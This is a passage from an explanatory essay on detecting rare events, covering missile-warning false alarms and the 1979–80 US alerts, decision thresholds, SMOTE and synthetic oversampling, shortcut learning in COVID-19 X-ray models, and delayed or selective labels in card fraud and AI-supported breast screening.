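Unlike a hospital stay, a missile watch runs day and night for decades. The number of false alarms over that time depends on how often the detector makes a decision, as well as on the probability that each decision is a false alarm. A supplier could quote the same probability of one in a million for three detectors with very different false-alarm rates. A detector that makes one decision an hour would give one false alarm in 114 years, one that decides every minute would give about one every two years, and one that decides every second would give about 32 a year.

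### A worked example for missile warning

Since the real figures are secret and nobody knows the chance of an attack, the example below uses assumptions:

- the detector decides once a minute whether an attack is under way
- the chance of a false alarm is one in a million per decision
- the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 per year
- the detector catches 99% of attacks

A year has 525,600 minutes, so at one false alarm per million minutes, the detector raises about 0.53 false alarms a year. If there are 0.001 attacks a year and it detects 99% of them, it raises 0.001 × 0.99, or 0.00099, real alarms a year. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 0.00099 / (0.5256 + 0.00099), or 0.19% (about one in 530). Yet this detector is more than 99.999% accurate, and its AUC is at least 0.99.

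Now suppose a second sensor checks every alarm. It confirms 95% of real alarms and mistakenly confirms 1% of false ones. That leaves slightly fewer real alarms, 0.00094 a year, and cuts false ones to 0.0053 a year. A confirmed alarm then has about a 15% chance of being real.

That figure assumes the two sensors' errors are unrelated. Suppose instead that 5% of the first sensor's false alarms come from a cause that always triggers both sensors. Those alone add 0.026 confirmed false alarms a year, about five times the total when errors are unrelated. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real falls to about 3%.

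| Arrangement | Average time between false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1.9 years | 0.19% |
| Two sensors with unrelated errors | 190 years | 15% |
| Two sensors, with 5% of false alarms sharing a cause | 32 years | 3% |

Confirmation by an independent sensor multiplies the odds of an attack by 95, but the shared cause of false alarms reduces that factor to 16. Even if the second sensor never confirmed any of the other false alarms, the probability of an attack would still be below 4%, so designers would gain more by finding and removing the shared cause than by improving the second sensor.

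The assumed chance of an attack matters just as much. An alarm from the single sensor has about a 2% chance of being real if the chance of an attack is 1 in 100 a year, and about a 0.02% chance if it is 1 in 10,000. For half of its alarms to be real at the original 1 in 1,000, the sensor could raise only about one false alarm every thousand years. Such a detector would be hard to build, and proving that it met this standard would be another problem.

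### The warning conferences of 1979 and 1980

Official counts from the Cold War provide a rough check on these numbers. When US sensors or computers indicated a possible threat, officers at several command posts held a telephone conference. A missile display conference brought in the duty officers. If they could not rule out a threat, a threat assessment conference added senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

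Two US senators who investigated a run of false alerts, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, published these figures:

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, to evaluate a possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

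In eighteen months, officers met 147 times to evaluate possible threats to North America, none of which was an attack. That is about 98 meetings a year, nearly 190 times the false-alarm rate in the worked example. Threat assessment conferences, which are closer to what most people would call a nuclear false alarm, happened two to three times a year, or about five times the assumed rate. The worked example therefore assumes fewer false alarms than occurred around 1980, but today's sensors and computers are very different, so the comparison is weak evidence about current performance.

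Not all of these were errors of launch detection. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The launches were real and not unusual, according to Odom (1980), *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a White House memo. The sensors had correctly detected one of the missiles, but its destination was uncertain, and the area it might reach, as first calculated from its track, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile.

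The other two threat assessment conferences began with faults in the computers that handled the sensor data. In November 1979 simulated data from a large mock attack got into the live warning system. In June 1980 a faulty chip put random 2s into messages where the number of attacking missiles should have been zero. More sensors would not have prevented either error, because both entered downstream of the sensors. Officers uncovered the errors partly by checking the sensor data directly. Some command posts received data straight from the satellites and one type of radar, and it showed no missiles.

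Four cases are too few to establish how often errors share a cause, and these four had passed an earlier check. But half of them came from equipment that handled data from many sensors, so the assumed 5% looks too low for any design that lacks those direct lines. If the figure were 50% and nobody could consult the sensors separately, a confirmed alarm in the worked example would have a 0.35% chance of being real.

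### When a crisis makes an attack more likely

A peacetime base rate is the wrong one to use during a crisis. Bayes' rule requires the best estimate of the probability of an attack just before the alarm, and an attack is more likely when two nuclear powers are already fighting than in peacetime.

Suppose the chance of an attack in one particular week is 1 in 100. With the two sensors that share 5% of their false alarms, the chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises from 3% to 94%, even though the sensors have not changed. Officers also consider how likely an attack is when they judge a warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the scepticism about the November 1979 warning to the low tension between Washington and Moscow at the time.

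A false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis because it is much more likely to be believed. The 94% also assumes that false alarms are no more frequent than usual. In a crisis, both sides may move forces, fire test missiles and jam each other's radars. Commanders may also reposition their own sensors, which Hart and Goldwater list as a source of unusual readings. If confirmed false alarms become ten times as frequent, the 94% falls to 61%.

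The 1 in 100 figure is also only somebody's judgement. If frightened leaders believe it but the true chance that week is 1 in 10,000, an alarm they consider 94% likely to be real has about a 14% chance of being real. They have no record of similar crises that would reveal the mistake. Their estimate may also depend on earlier output from the same warning system, as Soviet fears did on the VRYAN program. Counting that output in both the prior estimate and the alarm would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

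### Where to set the threshold

If alarms for a rare event are mostly false, someone has to decide how probable the event must be before the detector raises one. Decision theory has a simple rule for this. Let p be the probability that the event is real, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed event. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, and staying silent has an expected cost of pC_FN. The alarm is the cheaper choice when:

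p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a case of sepsis is 19 times as bad as checking a healthy patient, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A hospital that weighs the two errors this way should accept an alert that is wrong nine times in ten. Low precision can therefore be reasonable, but the rule works only if p is a well-calibrated probability, and Epic's score is not. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and the cutoff that gave 60% recall ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems.

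Dutta and colleagues used decision curves, which plot a model's net benefit across a range of thresholds, so they did not have to settle on one ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a missed case. Net benefit counts the real cases found and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by that ratio. Hospitals that disagree about the exact ratio can still agree to use a model if it does well over the whole range they consider reasonable.

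For a nuclear attack, the range is too wide for that. A false alarm could start an unintended war. A missed attack could kill a country's leaders and destroy the forces it relies on to hit back. If a government regards the two as equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If it regards a missed attack as 99 times worse, the threshold is 1%, and even the peacetime alarm, with a 3% chance of being real, exceeds it. If it regards a false alarm as 99 times worse, the threshold is 99%, and the crisis alarm, with a 94% chance of being real, falls short.

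Part of the disagreement is about facts. C_FN is only the extra harm caused by missing the warning, not all the harm done by the attack, so a country whose submarines would survive a first strike loses less by waiting. This may help explain why American and Chinese officials have feared different errors. But no experiment can measure the harm of a nuclear war started by mistake, and people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about how to weigh that harm against the harm of being caught unprepared.

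The harm a false alarm does also depends on how people respond to it. The American conferences had a series of thresholds, from a low one for waking a few officers to a much higher one for involving the president. In June 1980 the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, had orders to alert crews at any indication of an attack. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent because bombers need every minute to escape and starting their engines commits nobody to an attack. After the false alerts, new orders required him in most conditions to compare the computer's output with the direct sensor data before alerting crews.

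Such steps are still risky, because an adversary that detects bombers preparing to take off may put its own forces on alert. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 set off alert actions by bomber and missile forces and by the emergency airborne command post.

A program that raises alarms has to use some threshold, and if its probabilities are calibrated, any threshold implies a judgment about how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. An engineer who sets the threshold at 10% has treated a missed attack as nine times as bad as a false alarm, even if no official ever agreed to that figure.

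## Rebalancing the data and creating artificial positive examples

Engineers who have very few positive examples often change the training data before they consider where to set the detection threshold. A model trained to reduce its total error gains little from learning to recognize a class that makes up one case in a thousand, so engineers give that class more weight during training or create artificial examples of it. Both practices are common in fraud detection and medicine, but the evidence that they produce a better detector is weaker than their popularity suggests, and the usual methods need real positive examples to start from.

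### Four ways to rebalance a training set

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 negatives and 10 positives. Undersampling keeps the 10 positives and 10 randomly chosen negatives, and discards the other 9,990. Replication keeps everything and copies the positives until there are 10,000 of them. Class weighting leaves the data unchanged but multiplies the error on each positive by 1,000 when the program adjusts its settings. *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) treats replication and class weighting as equivalent, since 1,000 copies of a case affect the settings as much as one case with its error multiplied by 1,000.

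None of these methods produces a new positive. The fourth, SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), does. Chawla and colleagues published it in 2002, and more than 34,000 works now cite it, according to Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*. SMOTE takes a real positive, xᵢ, and picks another, xⱼ, from its nearest neighbours among the positives, usually the nearest five. It then places a synthetic example between them:

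x(new) = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If xᵢ is (2, 4), xⱼ is (6, 8) and λ is 0.25, the difference between the two points is (4, 4), a quarter of that is (1, 1), and the new point is (3, 5). SMOTE labels it positive and repeats the process until the classes balance.

Because λ stays between 0 and 1, the new point always lies on the straight segment between two real ones. If the first number were the count of missiles in an attack, SMOTE could use records of two and six missiles to create an attack with three, but never one with 300. The synthetic points form such regular lines that they reveal the original data. Intharah and colleagues describe a privacy attack by Ganev and colleagues that recovered 85% of the real positives on average by looking for where these lines cross.

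SMOTE places each artificial positive on a line segment between two real positives, so it needs at least two. With only one, it can only copy that point, and *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* (Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues, 2025) defines this case that way. With none, it cannot create any artificial positives.

Producing more synthetic examples does not make up for a shortage of real ones either. Ahmad and colleagues derived an upper bound on the gap between an average over SMOTE's points and the true average over all positives. One term of the bound shrinks in proportion to (k/n₁)^(1/d), where n₁ is the number of real positives, k the number of neighbours and d the number of features that describe each case. With five neighbours and ten features, going from 50 real positives to 5,000 reduces this factor only from 0.79 to 0.50.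 That term does not depend on the number of synthetic examples. The real gap may be much smaller than the bound, but the bound gives no reason to expect good results from a handful of real positives.

### How well rebalancing works

Researchers have proposed many variants of SMOTE. Intharah and colleagues collected 1,395 published comparisons, excluding ties, between a new variant and plain SMOTE, all run by the variants' inventors. The new variant won 79% of them. Of 69 papers that proposed a method for unbalanced data, 68 reported that their own method was the best overall.

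About half of the 71 experimental studies in the survey chose their settings using results on the test data, which favours whichever method the researchers spent most time adjusting. Only one study included plain class weights in its comparison. Intharah and colleagues used AI agents to extract and code most of this material, with a second pass or a human check at each step, so some counts may be slightly off, though small errors would hardly affect a figure like 68 out of 69.

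The gains are smaller when the tester isn't promoting a method of their own. In 2019 Kovács compared 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets. For each type of classifier, the best method beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009 in average AUC.

Intharah and colleagues also ran their own comparison of SMOTE with no rebalancing, using 106 datasets and six types of classifier. The result depended heavily on the performance measure used.

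| Measure | Share of 636 comparisons that SMOTE won | Depends on the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| G-mean (combines recall with the share of negatives that raise no alarm) | 83.5% | Yes |
| F1 (combines precision with recall) | 61.8% | Yes |
| AUC | 49.7% | No |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 34.3% | No |

SMOTE did well on the two measures that depend on a threshold. On AUC, which depends only on ranking, it won no more often than expected by chance. Balancing the training data raises the scores of all cases, so more of them exceed a fixed threshold of 0.5, which increases recall. Lowering the threshold has the same effect. With the two strongest classifiers in the comparison, tuning the threshold on the original data beat SMOTE even on G-mean, by about 0.04.

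*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result in ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes such as death from sepsis and undiagnosed diabetes. The team invited the developers of several published risk models to retrain them, changing only the balance of the training data. Replication lowered AUC by 0.002 and SMOTE by 0.01. Undersampling lowered it by 0.004, a difference that could be due to chance.

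Rebalancing made the stated probabilities less accurate. Andersen and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Rebalancing raised the score by between 0.029 and 0.080. For comparison, a program that gives every patient a 5% risk has a Brier score of 0.048 if 5% of patients have the event. The outcomes in this study occurred in roughly 2% to 35% of cases, so it provides little direct evidence about events as rare as one in a million.

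Some impressive results in applied work come from mistakenly creating synthetic examples before setting aside the test cases, which puts near-copies of the test cases in the training set. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications rebalance the whole dataset before separating out the test cases. In research on premature birth, Vandewiele and colleagues found more than 20 studies with near-perfect scores that fell sharply once the test cases were set aside first.

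Oversampling helps in some settings. In Kovács's comparison, SMOTE raised the average AUC of a single decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881, and that of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, from 0.857 to 0.900. His tests did not include the stronger programs that combine hundreds of trees. Independent studies have mostly found no benefit for those programs, but there are exceptions. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested two such programs on five datasets and reported that average AUC rose from 0.850 to 0.867. An engineer who has to use a simple classifier, or cannot change the threshold, therefore has a reason to try SMOTE, though all these gains came from datasets with dozens or thousands of real positives.

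### The "redundant or invalid" argument

The strongest claim against synthetic examples comes from a July 2026 preprint, *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh, 2026), which tested 91 methods on data about fraud, disease, surgery, road accidents and forest cover. It compared each method with the best of three simple alternatives, which were leaving the data unchanged, weighting the classes and tuning the threshold. The median gain in F1 was below 0.01, and even the largest gains were small enough to be due to chance.

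The methods usually made calibration worse. With logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, at least 89% of the methods worsened it on each dataset. The exceptions came from programs that combine many decision trees. On the road-accident data, at most about a quarter of the methods worsened their calibration.

Hassanat and colleagues explain the poor results by arguing that synthetic positives are either redundant or invalid. They call a synthetic positive valid to the extent that real cases with the same features are positive. If positives and negatives look different, synthetic positives are valid, but an ordinary classifier can already separate the classes without them. If the classes look alike, the classifier needs help, but a synthetic positive is then invalid because real cases with its features are more often negative than positive.

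To illustrate this, they generated artificial data with 20 negatives for every positive and gradually moved the classes apart. As they did, the share of invalid synthetic examples fell from 79% to 2%, but oversampling never beat the alternatives that require less computation.

Real positives can also fail the test that labels synthetic examples "invalid." When Hassanat and colleagues applied it to the road-accident data, 84% of the real positives came out invalid, almost the same as the 85% for a typical synthetic method. That is no reason to discard the real positives, so a high invalid share cannot show by itself that synthetic examples do harm.

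The claim that synthetic positives are redundant is stronger. If they follow the same distribution as real ones, adding them has the same effect as a class weight, and if they do not, they also add distortion. But the proof assumes a program that has already learned all it can from the data. A program with ten real positives would learn a great deal from a thousand more that were faithful to reality. SMOTE cannot supply them because it works only from the same ten. Hassanat and colleagues accept that a generator could pass their test if it added new information, for example from a model of the mechanism that produces the event.

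### Why synthetic examples cannot vouch for themselves

Researchers have usually checked a synthetic positive by finding the nearest case in the training data and accepting the synthetic one if that case is positive. But SMOTE puts each new point between two real positives, so the nearest case is often one of those two, and synthetic points rarely fail the check.

Hassanat and colleagues split the real data in half, created synthetic examples from one half and compared them with the other. On a heart disease dataset, 19 of the 91 methods passed the old check, but none passed the new one. One of their own earlier methods had a perfect score on the old check because it kept only the points that passed. Under the new test, 49% of its points on the heart data counted as negatives. The test is more credible because they published that result about their own method, although other researchers have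 yet to confirm it.

They also proved a more general result, which works as follows:

1. Take a small region of possible readings that contains at most a share ε of all cases.
2. Imagine two worlds that are identical outside the region. In the first, every case inside it is positive. In the second, every case inside it is negative.
3. Let a generator place all its synthetic positives in the region. They are all right in the first world and all wrong in the second.
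4. Draw n real cases for training. The chance that any of them falls in the region is at most nε.
5. If none does, the training data and the synthetic examples are the same in both worlds, and no check that uses only these can tell the worlds apart.

If a region contains one case in a million, a training set of 10,000 cases has at most a 1% chance of including a telltale case from it. Creating more synthetic examples does not change this. New real data can resolve the question, but it takes about a million cases before one is likely to fall in the region.

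This worst case shows that checking synthetic examples against the data that produced them can miss even a total failure. It does not show that synthetic examples are generally wrong. Missile warning is close to this worst case because the region is the set of readings that only a real attack would produce, and no peacetime recording falls inside it. Only evidence from outside the recordings, such as the physics of missiles, could favour one world over the other.

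### What a stated 50% means after balancing

Balancing changes the meaning of the program's probabilities. If the event makes up a share π of real cases and the training data has equal numbers of both classes, training multiplies the odds of the event by (1 − π)/π. To recover the true odds, an engineer has to reverse this:

true odds = stated odds × π / (1 − π)

Suppose the event occurs in one case in a thousand. A stated probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 1/999 gives odds of 1 to 999, or a true probability of 0.1%. The table also shows the result for an event that occurs in one case in 100,000.

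| Stated after balanced training | True probability if the base rate is 1 in 1,000 | True probability if the base rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 99% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 1% |

A bank can get the base rate for the formula by counting its frauds, but missile warning has no record of attacks from which to calculate one. If a program trained on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events rates an alarm as 99.9% likely to be an attack, the corrected probability could be 50% or 1%, depending on the base rate its users assume. A threshold that weighs the harm of a false alarm against that of a missed attack has to be applied to the true probability.

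The formula works for undersampling, replication and class weights because they change only how much each class counts. SMOTE also changes what the positives look like. Liu found that the formula did not correct SMOTE's probabilities, although SMOTE had distorted them only slightly. SMOTE raised the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.052 to 0.061, while undersampling raised it to 0.186. On a dataset with 70 negatives for every positive, undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395, mainly because it left only about 50 cases to train on.

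Another remedy is to recalibrate by setting aside some real cases, observing how often the event occurs at each score, and fitting a curve that converts scores into probabilities. This cut the gap for SMOTE to 0.021, lower than for the untouched data. Hassanat and colleagues had less success, but they allowed only a single shift of all the scores. After that shift, 86% of the models with synthetic examples were still worse calibrated than the original.

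The two results are compatible because a curve can correct more than a single shift can. But if SMOTE leads a program to give the same score to two cases with different true probabilities, any curve will also assign them the same probability, and an average over cases with similar scores would not reveal the problem. Recalibration also needs real positives among the cases set aside. Without any, the observed frequency is zero at every score, so the curve would assign every alarm a probability of zero.

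### Simulated attacks

An attack detector's positive training examples would all have to be simulated. Engineers can use physics to calculate what a particular sensor would record, then vary the missile, the weather and the number of launches. They don't need a recorded attack as a starting point, and they can simulate 300 missiles even if nobody has ever recorded more than a few launched together.

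A simulation adds knowledge from physics, whereas SMOTE only rearranges the positives it already has, so the case against SMOTE does not refute the use of simulation. Hassanat and colleagues allow this exception, but their demand for withheld real data still applies, because a simulator's output will always agree with its own assumptions. For launch detection, engineers can meet this demand by tuning the simulator on some recorded launches and comparing its output with other launches they have withheld. For attack assessment, they cannot meet it, whether they use the simulation to train the detector or to test it.

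Lyu and colleagues suggest a partial solution to the lack of positives. They use the same generator to make synthetic examples of the common class, which has plenty of real cases, and measure how much the program's errors differ between the synthetic and real examples. They then apply that difference as a correction to the rare class. In their experiments, this helped most when the synthetic examples were badly distorted.

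In missile warning, engineers could simulate peacetime test launches, compare the simulations with recordings of the real launches, and use the differences to correct simulated attacks. This relies on the simulator's errors being similar for tests and attacks, which is a fair assumption for the brightness of a missile's plume but much harder to defend for the timing and targets of an attack.

### Learning the source instead of the event

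Even an accurate simulation can mislead a classifier if all the positives are simulated and all the negatives are recorded. Many medical research teams made a similar mistake early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they trained programs to detect the disease in chest X-rays. Hospitals had released few images of COVID-19 patients, so the teams took positives from one source and negatives from another.

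In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach. Their positives were 408 images that others had collected from scientific articles and websites. Their negatives came from a set of 112,120 images taken at a single American hospital. The program did very well on new images from the same two sources, but lost half its predictive performance on images from Spain.

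To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues mapped which parts of each image affected the result. The program often relied on the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the two sources. It also used arrows that authors had drawn on published images, and the edges of the picture, which reflect how the patient was positioned. The researchers then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

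DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations. Simpler programs did no better on the outside images, and it didn't help to use stricter labels that counted only patients with signs of COVID-19 visible to a radiologist. The program may have relied partly on real signs of disease, since the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they concluded that this accounted for only a minority of its performance.

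Drawing positives and negatives from more similar sources did not solve the problem. A second program, trained on images from the same region of Spain, also failed on outside images. Testing on outside data is not a complete safeguard either, because differences in how patients were positioned appeared in both collections, so a program could use them and still pass the test.

Other researchers found the same kind of error. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* (2020) warns against "Frankenstein datasets" pieced together from public collections. It also warns against including X-rays of children, because a program can then score well by telling children from adults. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* calls such shortcuts a major reason a review one year into the pandemic found a lack of models fit for clinical use. It adds that more data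 does not necessarily help.

This problem predates COVID-19. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on an X-ray. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a program for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.94 on images with a drain, where doctors had already made the diagnosis, and 0.77 on images without one.

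An attack detector could learn the same shortcut. Simulated readings may be slightly too smooth, or lack a flicker that the real sensor produces. If every attack in the training data has such a flaw and no peacetime recording does, the program can tell the two apart perfectly without learning anything about attacks. It would do just as well on simulated attacks held back for testing. But readings of a real attack would come from real sensors and lack the flaw, so the program could classify them as peacetime.

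Peacetime testing would make this worse by building confidence in the program. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning* advises COVID-19 researchers to test their programs on images from before the disease existed, where every alarm must be false. A program that had learned to recognise a simulator's output would pass the equivalent test, since it would classify every peacetime recording as negative. It might also raise a very confident false alarm if simulated data entered the live system, as it did in November 1979.

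Engineers can look for such traces before they train the detector. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each respond to one irrelevant property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness or contrast. If one of these programs can tell the positives from the negatives, the dataset contains a shortcut. The researchers found that sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in a popular COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three assembled by medical professionals. They also applied the test to real and synthetic X-rays. Engineers could compare real and simulated launches in the same way, though the test would find only the traces they thought to look for.

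Correcting for a trace is difficult when the source and the label match exactly. Some training methods make a program ignore which source a case came from, but DeGrave and colleagues point out that these cannot work here, because removing the information about the source also removes the information about the label. Engineers have to change the data instead. For launch detection, they can add recorded launches to the positives and simulated fires and sunlit clouds to the negatives, so that each class includes both recorded and simulated cases.

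For attack assessment, every positive example is still simulated. Engineers can also simulate exercises and test launches, so that the simulator's artifacts appear in both classes. But the program could then learn only the differences between simulated attacks and simulated exercises that the simulation's designers put there, deliberately or by accident.

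## Ground truth that comes late, in part or never

Ground truth is independent knowledge of what really happened, used to score a detector's output. The designer of a simulated attack chooses its label, but the label for a real case has to come from outside the detector, for example from an investigation or a biopsy. Some labels take minutes, some take years, and many cases never get one. These delays and missing labels determine which of a detector's error rates anyone can measure.

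### Labels for card fraud

A card company has about a tenth of a second to approve a payment, so it catches many frauds only afterwards, when an investigator checks an alert and blocks the card. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured this delay in one working system. Investigators blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. Nobody suspected some frauds until cardholders reported them weeks later.

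Until someone reports a fraud, it is recorded as a legitimate payment. A program trained on last week's payments therefore learns from some wrong labels, but one trained only on older payments misses the newest kinds of fraud. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that averages the scores of two classifiers, one trained on old payments whose labels have settled and the other on recent alerts that investigators have checked.

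Waiting also brings new evidence. More than 90% of the cards in Nguyen and colleagues' data had another payment within a day of the first fraud, and a network that used later payments caught more frauds than one limited to earlier payments. Missile crews also get more evidence by waiting, but they can wait only minutes.

Most payments never get a checked label, which is a bigger problem than delay. In the system that Carcillo and colleagues studied, about 0.2% of payments were fraudulent. Investigators had time to check 100 alerts a day and chose the payments with the highest scores, so the program's scores determined which cases it could learn from.

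### Selective labels

Researchers call labels selective when an earlier decision determines which cases receive them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which arises when doctors establish who has a disease only among the patients they choose to test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea back to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983.

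Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments in a day, of which 20 are fraudulent. Investigators check the 100 payments that the fraud detector scored highest and find 12 frauds. Cardholders report three more a few weeks later, and nobody ever notices the remaining five.

| Source of the labels | Known frauds | Caught by the program | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators only | 12 | 12 | 100% |
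| Investigators and cardholders | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| Perfect knowledge | 20 | 12 | 60% |

If labels came only from investigators, measured recall would be 100% however many frauds the program missed. The missing labels would also harm training. If the eight missed frauds all used a new trick, the next version of the program would train on 12 older kinds of fraud and none that used the trick. It would give the new trick low scores again, so investigators would still have no reason to look.

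Random checks could break this cycle, but they are expensive when the event is rare. If the bank checked 100 of the other 9,900 payments at random, it would have a 92% chance of finding no fraud. Carcillo and colleagues say choosing all checks this way would be too expensive for any real system.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes a compromise for insurance claims. Investigators choose claims at random but give more suspicious claims a higher chance of selection. They can then correct for the uneven selection by weighting each fraud they find. For example, a fraud found among claims with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as about 50 frauds.

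The correction works only if every case has some chance of being checked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because experts agree completely about some cases. If every judge would detain a certain kind of defendant, reweighting cannot show what those defendants would have done if released.

In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that a bank cannot use scores and past labels alone to tell how many of a program's latest automatic approvals were wrong. Until the labels for those payments arrive, the same data are consistent with every approval being right and with every approval being wrong. The reasoning resembles the proof that synthetic examples cannot establish their own validity. Deng's remedy combines random audits with an explicit assumption about how fast fraud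 can change between the audit and the present. With simulated audits on three financial datasets, and assuming no change, the method allowed a program to handle between 67% and 84% of cases without human review.

### Cancers that surface between appointments

Breast screening has selective labels too, because a woman whose mammogram looks clear does not have a biopsy. But an undetected tumour often grows until it causes symptoms. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Cancer registries record these cases, so researchers can eventually count many of the misses.

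The first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, a Swedish study called MASAI, used interval cancers as its main outcome. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups after their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each image, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious spots and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read most of the rest. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's images they would read.

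Radiologists decided whom to call back for further tests, and pathology reports determined who had cancer. (Screening programmes call the first step "recall", but here that word keeps its earlier meaning.) *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers after two years. The raw interval-cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

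| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False positives | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Precision | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

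With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The result for interval cancers is weaker. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading would not raise their rate by more than 20%, and it did. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer credits AI with the 12% reduction, but Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026), in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, call it non-significant, which is the safer interpretation.

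Even after two years, the ground truth is incomplete. Recall in the table is the share of known cancers (those found at screening plus interval cancers) that screening found, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Two random groups of nearly equal size should contain about the same number of cancers, but the AI group's total is 65 higher, and chance would seldom produce a gap that large. Many of the extra tumours that radiologists found with AI probably had counterparts in the control group that had not yet caused symptoms. If the control group really had as many cancers as the AI group, its recall was about 62%, not 73.8%. The AI group's recall is probably too high as well, because some tumours will have been missed at screening and still not diagnosed two years later.

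Some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm. Bertolaccini and colleagues cite a British review that put such overdiagnosis at 11% to 19% in mammography screening generally. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive type of early tumour. But none of the trial's three analyses had overdiagnosis or breast cancer deaths as an endpoint, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

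An interval cancer is one that screening did not catch, but a better reader would not necessarily have caught it either. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers from a Norwegian programme, knowing where each tumour was later found. They judged eight (17%) to be obvious misses. In 19 (41%), they found nothing at the site that would have justified calling the woman back. The rest showed faint or ambiguous signs.

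### The half-empty table for attacks

Missile warning crews can identify a false alarm sooner than banks or hospitals can. A ballistic missile lands within about half an hour of launch, so if nothing has landed by then, the alarm was false. Hours without an alarm can be labeled too, because nobody could overlook a nuclear attack that the system had missed.

The table shows ten years of results for the single-sensor detector from the base-rate example, which makes one decision a minute.

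| What was happening | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No attack | 5 | 5,255,995 | 5,256,000 |

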